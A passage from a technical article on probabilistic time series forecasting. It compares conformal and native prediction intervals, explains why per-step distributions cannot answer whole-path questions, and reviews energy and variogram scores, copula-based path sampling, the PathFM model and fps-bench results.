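| 10 datasets, TiRex | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 10 datasets, TimesFM 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 datasets, TabPFN-TS | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 22 datasets, TiRex | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| 22 datasets, TimesFM 2.5 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 22 datasets, TabPFN-TS | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.86 |

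Split conformal intervals scored 17% to 31% worse than the models' own. On the ten datasets, split conformal intervals around TiRex's forecasts had similar average coverage to TiRex's own intervals (79% and 80% of outcomes) and were slightly narrower on average (0.36 and 0.39). They scored worse because the score adds a penalty for misses to the width, and that penalty was 0.36 for the conformal intervals and 0.20 for TiRex's own. TiRex's own intervals were wider when large errors were likely, while the width of the conformal intervals was nearly constant.

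RareCP roughly matched the models' own intervals on the ten datasets, but Heurich and colleagues had tuned its settings on earlier data from those datasets. For the other 12 of the 22 datasets, the averages imply a score of about 1.34 for RareCP with TiRex, compared with 1.03 for TiRex's own intervals.

Heurich and colleagues argue that conformal prediction still has the advantage of a coverage guarantee, but the guarantee depends on conditions that time series do not meet. They also trained RareCP on the same past errors they used to calculate its intervals, which violates another condition in their analysis. On the 22 datasets, RareCP's intervals around TiRex's forecasts covered 75% of outcomes, while TiRex's own intervals covered 80%.

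A point model with added intervals can therefore match the average coverage of a model with its own distribution, but in this comparison it matched the interval quality only with a correction trained and tuned on similar data. The experiment covers only one-step forecasts with 80% intervals and a context of 64 values, so it doesn't show how the two approaches compare in the tails or over long horizons. Added intervals also require a record of past errors. A model with its own distribution can provide intervals from its first forecast, and the user can relabel them once enough outcomes are available.

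## Can per-step distributions answer questions about whole paths?

Suppose a model forecasts a shop's demand for the next two days. The predictive distribution for each day is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and both distributions are correct. The shop has 230 units and no delivery before the third day, so its owner wants to know how likely total demand is to exceed 230. The two distributions don't determine the answer:

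- If the days are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 14.1, and the chance is 1.7%.
- If the days move together exactly, the standard deviation is 20, and the chance is 6.7%.
- If a busy day always comes with an equally quiet one, the total is always 200, and the chance is 0.

The per-step distributions are the same in all three cases, so the CRPS and the coverage at each step cannot distinguish them. The chance that the total exceeds 230 can be even higher than when the two days move together. The total can exceed 230 only if at least one day exceeds 115, so the chance is at most 6.7% + 6.7% = 13.4%. It reaches this limit if both days are in their top 13.4% at the same times, with the highest values of one day paired with the lowest values in that range for the other.

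### Which questions need paths

Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any continuous per-step distributions. Their proof starts from Sklar's theorem, which splits a joint distribution into two parts:

P(Y₁ ≤ y₁, …, Y_h ≤ y_h) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_h(y_h))

The functions F are the per-step distributions. The function C, called a copula, is the joint distribution of the ranks u = F(y), the probability integral transform values used in calibration checks. Any copula can go with any set of per-step distributions. For two days, the copula is u₁ · u₂ if the days are independent, min(u₁, u₂) if they move together, and max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0) if they offset each other.

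The proof contrasts the last two. For example, the chance that both days are at or below their medians is C(0.5, 0.5), which is 50% if the days move together and 0 if they offset each other. A model could therefore predict each day's distribution perfectly without determining this probability.

The table shows how the dependence affects several questions about the shop.

| Question | Independent | Together | Offsetting |
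|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Expected number of days above 115 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Total above 230 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| At least one day above 115 | 12.9% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Both days above 115 | 0.4% | 6.7% | 0% |
| First day above 115 is day 2 | 6.2% | 0% | 6.7% |

Only the first two rows are the same whatever the dependence between days, because expected values add up regardless of how the days are related. Prediction intervals for a single step don't need paths either. The chance of a high total, the height of the peak, the time of the first crossing and the length of a run above a threshold all require paths.

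Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that assuming independence underestimates persistence and extremes. That is right for high totals and long runs, but when days are positively correlated, the assumption overestimates the chance of at least one threshold crossing. A maintenance team that assumes independence would then expect too many alarms overall but too few long ones.

Per-step distributions are enough to compute the expected total over a window, but not the total's quantiles. The shop's 0.9 quantiles for the two days add up to 225.6, while the 0.9 quantile of the total is 218.1 if the days are independent. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note this limit in their paper, but their advice on choosing scores still lists window totals among the tasks that need only per-step distributions.

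Per-step distributions can still give safe limits. If a user allows each hour a miss probability of 0.1/24, the resulting band contains the whole 24-hour path with a probability of at least 90%. For normal distributions, this band extends 2.87 standard deviations in each direction. If the hours moved together exactly, 1.64 would be enough, so the band may be far wider than necessary. It also requires the 0.002 and 0.998 quantiles, which none of the quantile models described so far predicts. With sample paths, the user can instead measure each path's largest deviation from the center, in units of the spread at that step, and widen the band until it contains 90% of the paths.

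### The energy score and the variogram score

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths. If X and X′ are independent sample paths from the forecast and y is the observed path, it is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all steps. With a single step, this is the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite expected length, according to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), so only the true joint distribution has the lowest expected score.

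Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015) to focus on dependence. It compares the difference between each pair of steps with the difference that the forecast leads one to expect:

VS(F, y) = Σ (|y_s − y_t|ᵖ − E|X_s − X_t|ᵖ)², over all pairs of steps s < t

The power p is usually 0.5. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on these expected differences.

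Suppose the shop's two days really have a correlation of 0.9. The following table compares four forecasts, with lower scores being better.

| Forecast | Chance of a total above 230 | Expected energy score | Expected variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.2% | 8.27 | 0.55 |
| Days independent | 1.7% | 8.63 | 2.38 |
| Days move together exactly | 6.7% | 8.33 | 3.57 |
| Correct correlation, both days 50 too high | Almost 100% | 62.6 | 0.55 |

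The independent forecast understates the risk of running out by a factor of almost four, but its energy score is only 4% worse than the correct forecast's. Its variogram score is more than four times as high. But a forecast that is 50 units too high every day has the same variogram score as the correct one, because a constant error cancels in the differences between days.

The energy score also ranks the fully dependent forecast above the independent one, while the variogram score does the reverse. The energy score's order is better for the shop's question, because the fully dependent forecast gives nearly the right chance of a high total. The variogram score's order makes more sense for someone interested in day-to-day changes, because the fully dependent forecast rules out any change.

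Researchers disagree about how serious the energy score's weakness is. Pinson and Tastu (2013) concluded from simulations that it distinguishes dependence poorly, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) reports that Scheuerer and Hamill confirmed this in higher dimensions. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk (2019) object that the size of a change in the score means little, and that the score should be judged by whether a statistical test over many forecasts can detect the change. They found that the energy score performed comparably well by this standard. However, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, found that the variogram score with p = 0.5 did better in simulations based on commodity prices, currencies and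 interest rates.

### Building paths from quantiles

A user of a quantile model can generate sample paths by choosing a copula. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, use a Gaussian copula with a single parameter ρ:

1. Draw one standard normal number for each future step, with correlation ρ^|s−t| between steps s and t.
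2. Convert each number into a rank between 0 and 1 with the normal cumulative distribution function.
3. At each step, read off the model's quantile for that rank.

If ρ is 0, the ranks are independent and the path jumps up and down. If ρ is 1, one rank applies to every step, so a path that starts at the 0.9 quantile stays there. Baron and colleagues set ρ to the correlation between consecutive values in the context. The Gaussian copula describes only the dependence between ranks, so the per-step distributions can have any shape. Because the models output only a few quantiles, Baron and colleagues interpolate linearly between them and add exponential tails beyond the outermost ones.

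Baron and colleagues tested the method with TimesFM, TiRex and a small Chronos-Bolt on data from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting competitions. They compared it with drawing one step at a time and feeding each draw back into the model. The copula paths had similar or better variogram scores and often a better CRPS, especially at long horizons. They attribute this to errors that accumulate when a model repeatedly takes its own output as input. On daily M4 data, the copula method was 3.7 times as fast as step-by-step sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast for TiRex and 100 times as fast for TimesFM.

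In theory, a path forecast requires the dependence between forecast errors, not the correlation in the history, which also reflects trends and slow changes in level that the model may predict correctly. If sales follow a predictable upward trend plus independent noise, consecutive values are highly correlated, but the forecast errors are independent. In the earlier price example, where each change is independent, the forecast errors at the first two steps have a correlation of 0.71, but consecutive prices in a long history have a correlation close to 1.

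This crude estimate does well in practice. In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of dependence, using 14 fev-bench tasks that each have several related series. For Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2, they fixed a set of 100 values at every step and changed only which values belonged to the same path. The table shows the improvement over independent ranks, averaged over the three models.

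| Correlation between neighboring steps | Energy score | Variogram score over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 20.3% |
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 14.6% |
| Estimated from history | 2.6% | 21.5% |

A fixed correlation of 0.9 did almost as well as one estimated from each series' history, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to come from accounting for the fact that neighboring steps tend to be high or low together, even if the strength of that correlation is only approximate.

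The results also bear on the dispute about the energy score. Adding dependence over time improved the score by less than 3%, but the improvement appeared on all 14 datasets, which fits Ziel and Berk's view that a small change can still be consistent. The practical effect was larger, as the CRPS for the highest value across all steps and series improved by 25%.

Dependence between series mattered less. When Choi and colleagues linked the series through their historical correlations, the variogram score for pairs of series improved by 4.7%, and the energy score barely changed. The links made the variogram score worse on three of the 14 datasets.

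### PathFM, a model that generates paths directly

PathFM, which Yao and colleagues released in October 2026, learns the dependence between steps instead of assuming it. Like Sundial, it uses flow matching, but it turns one draw of noise into a complete path for all the related series together, whereas Sundial treats each series separately.

Flow matching normally needs many runs of the network per path. Yao and colleagues reduced this to one or two with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a slower teacher. They divided the process of turning noise into a forecast into 20 intervals and trained the student to predict the movement in all 20 in one run. A version with 126 million parameters generates 32 paths for one series in 52 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L4 graphics processor. Chronos-2 with independent ranks takes 23 milliseconds and TimesFM-3 takes 161.

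The faster student also made it practical to train directly on a forecast score. In the last stage, the model generates eight paths for each training example and is trained to minimize their fair CRPS, which corrects for the small number of samples, while continuing to imitate the teacher. This CRPS scores each step separately, so the dependence between steps has to come from flow matching. Yao and colleagues found that adding the energy score at this stage made no measurable difference, and that adding the CRPS of each path's mean and maximum made the paths slightly worse.

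PathFM's per-step distributions are still somewhat too narrow. With 512 paths, the 300-million-parameter version's 90% intervals contained 86.5% of outcomes on fev-bench.

### What fps-bench measures

Public benchmarks score each step separately, so Yao and colleagues built Forecast Path Score Bench (fps-bench) to evaluate paths. It uses 94 of the 100 fev-bench tasks, leaving out those with missing values that prevent some scores from being computed. Each model supplies 32 paths per forecast, and the benchmark computes six scores:

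- the energy score of the path
- the energy score of the changes from step to step
- the variogram score
- the CRPS of the total over the horizon
- the CRPS of the maximum
- the CRPS of the first time the path exceeds a recent high.

The benchmark combines these into a skill score the same way fev-bench does, so higher is better. For quantile models, Yao and colleagues tried several ways of building paths and report the best one for each model.

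| Model | Source of dependence | Per-step skill (fev-bench) | Path skill (fps-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathFM-300M | Learned | 0.4735 | 0.5458 |
| TimesFM-3 | Estimated from history | 0.4900 | 0.5446 |
| PathFM-126M | Learned | 0.4640 | 0.5386 |
| Chronos-2 | Estimated from history | 0.4728 | 0.5274 |
| Toto 2.0 (2.5 billion) | Estimated from history | 0.4442 | 0.4984 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | None | 0.4220 | 0.4675 |
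| TiRex-2 | None | 0.4550 | 0.4631 |
| TiRex | None | 0.4258 | 0.4271 |
| Sundial | Learned | 0.3342 | 0.4009 |

PathFM-300M and TimesFM-3 are effectively tied, since the 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.010 to 0.013. Which model is ahead depends on the sampling method. The table uses noise that Yao and colleagues spread evenly over its range. With 32 ordinary random draws, TimesFM-3 was slightly ahead (0.5373 against 0.5341), while with 2,000 draws, PathFM-300M was slightly ahead (0.5543 against 0.5486). Neither difference was significant.

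TiRex-2 does better than Toto 2.0 in the per-step column but worse in the path column. This reversal may reflect how Yao and colleagues built the paths more than how good the two models are. They estimated dependence from history for Toto 2.0 but used independent ranks for TiRex-2. Switching from independent ranks to the history method raised the path skill of both Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 by 0.053, and the same gain would lift TiRex-2 to about 0.516, above Toto 2.0. Choi and colleagues found that TiRex-2 also benefits from added dependence.

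Generating samples does not guarantee good paths either. Toto 1 came last of all the models, with a path skill of 0.2462, and did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on changes between steps and on the maximum. This is to be expected from a model that draws each step within a block separately.

Anyone with a quantile model can use the comparison of dependence assumptions. For each method, the table shows the better of two tail treatments, either ending the distribution at the outermost predicted quantile or adding exponential tails.

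| Dependence | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rank at every step | 0.4602 | 0.4741 |
| Independent ranks | 0.4747 | 0.4918 |
| Rank patterns from past blocks | 0.5066 | 0.5257 |
| D-vine, a flexible copula built from pairs | 0.5205 | 0.5358 |
| One correlation from history | 0.5274 | 0.5446 |

The single correlation beat the more flexible methods and a variant labeled "residual AR(1)", which presumably removes predictable patterns before estimating the correlation and should in theory have done better. Exponential tails improved results with the single correlation but worsened them with independent ranks, probably because independent draws produce too many extremes. Over 48 steps, a path with independent ranks has a 38% chance of exceeding the 0.99 quantile at least once, while a path with the same rank throughout has a 1% chance.

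### How much do learned paths add?

The overall tie hides different strengths.

| Score | PathFM-300M | TimesFM-3 with history |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.4995 | 0.5061 |
| Energy of changes | 0.4595 | 0.4574 |
| Variogram | 0.6305 | 0.6171 |
| Total | 0.5476 | 0.5586 |
| Maximum | 0.5234 | 0.4860 |
| First crossing | 0.5924 | 0.6171 |

PathFM's loss is about 7% lower for the maximum, so a grid operator worried about peak load might prefer it. A maintenance team waiting for a threshold crossing might prefer TimesFM-3, whose loss is about 6% lower for the first crossing.

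TimesFM-3 also has better per-step distributions, so the comparison mixes two differences between the models. To separate them, Yao and colleagues took 128 paths from PathFM-300M, kept every value at every step, and changed only how the values combined into paths. The original paths had a skill of 0.5524. Reordering the values with a correlation estimated from history lowered skill to 0.5321, and reordering them independently lowered it to 0.4668. Both drops were statistically significant.

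PathFM has therefore learned something about dependence that a single correlation misses. But using that correlation, which requires no training, closes about three-quarters of the gap between independent and learned paths. TimesFM-3 with the correlation nearly matches PathFM, because its better per-step distributions compensate for most of what the correlation misses. Someone who already uses a strong quantile model gains much more from adding a simple dependence between steps than from switching models, at least on average over these tasks.

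Learned paths had a clearer advantage with little history. When Yao and colleagues limited both models to 64 past values, PathFM-300M scored 0.4343 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.4028, a significant difference. They argue that a short history makes it hard to estimate the correlation. If so, fixing the correlation at 0.9 might remove part of the gap, given the results of Choi and colleagues, but the experiment didn't test this. The short context may also degrade TimesFM-3's per-step forecasts more than PathFM-300M's. With 8,192 past values, the difference shrank to 0.0073 and was no longer significant.

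Yao and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the model that ranks first on it. Most of them work at Amazon, and several also helped develop Chronos-2. The result is so close that their choice of scores affects the ranking. TimesFM-3 would lead by 0.556 to 0.550 without the score for the maximum. However, they gave the competing models stronger paths than independent sampling would have, and they state that the lead over TimesFM-3 is not significant. The fixed-value experiment depends less on the choice of scores, because PathFM's original paths beat the reordered ones on all six scores.

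### Chaotic systems

Paths matter even more when a model must continue a series far beyond its output window. Yao and colleagues tested such continuations on 135 chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection whose state circles one of two lobes and switches between them irregularly. The equations contain no randomness, but tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different futures. No model can match the exact path for long, so they checked whether a 4,096-step continuation still behaved like the system.

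For this test, Yao and colleagues trained a separate version of PathFM on simulated chaotic systems. They compared it with PANDA, a model designed for such data, and with fine-tuned versions of Chronos-2 and the original Chronos. The table shows the percentage error at two horizons and the distance between the states the continuation visits and those the real system visits. Lower values are better for both measures.

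| Model | Error over 64 steps | Error over 512 steps | Distance between visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathFM, ten steps per path | 16.45 | 34.50 | 0.251 |
| PANDA | 19.09 | 41.22 | 0.588 |
| Chronos-2 | 21.07 | 40.07 | 9.686 |
| Original Chronos | 24.80 | 47.24 | 0.411 |
| Another real path | – | – | 0.047 |

In the Lorenz example, forecasts from Chronos-2 and PANDA collapsed toward the center within 256 steps, while PathFM's kept switching between the lobes. Chronos-2 and PANDA each feed a point forecast back into the context. Once the possible futures have spread over both lobes, a median can fall between them, where the real system rarely goes. The next forecast then starts from that unrealistic state. PathFM continues each sampled path separately, so each one can stay realistic.

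The original Chronos also continues sampled paths. It had the largest errors at both horizons, yet its continuations visited more realistic states than PANDA's, so sampling itself probably explains part of PathFM's advantage. PathFM's lead over the original Chronos on visited states was also much smaller on the 30 systems outside PathFM's training data (0.299 against 0.332). Yao and colleagues did not continue Chronos-2 from random draws or from paths built with a copula, so the experiment is stronger evidence that feeding back point forecasts does harm than that learned dependence helps.
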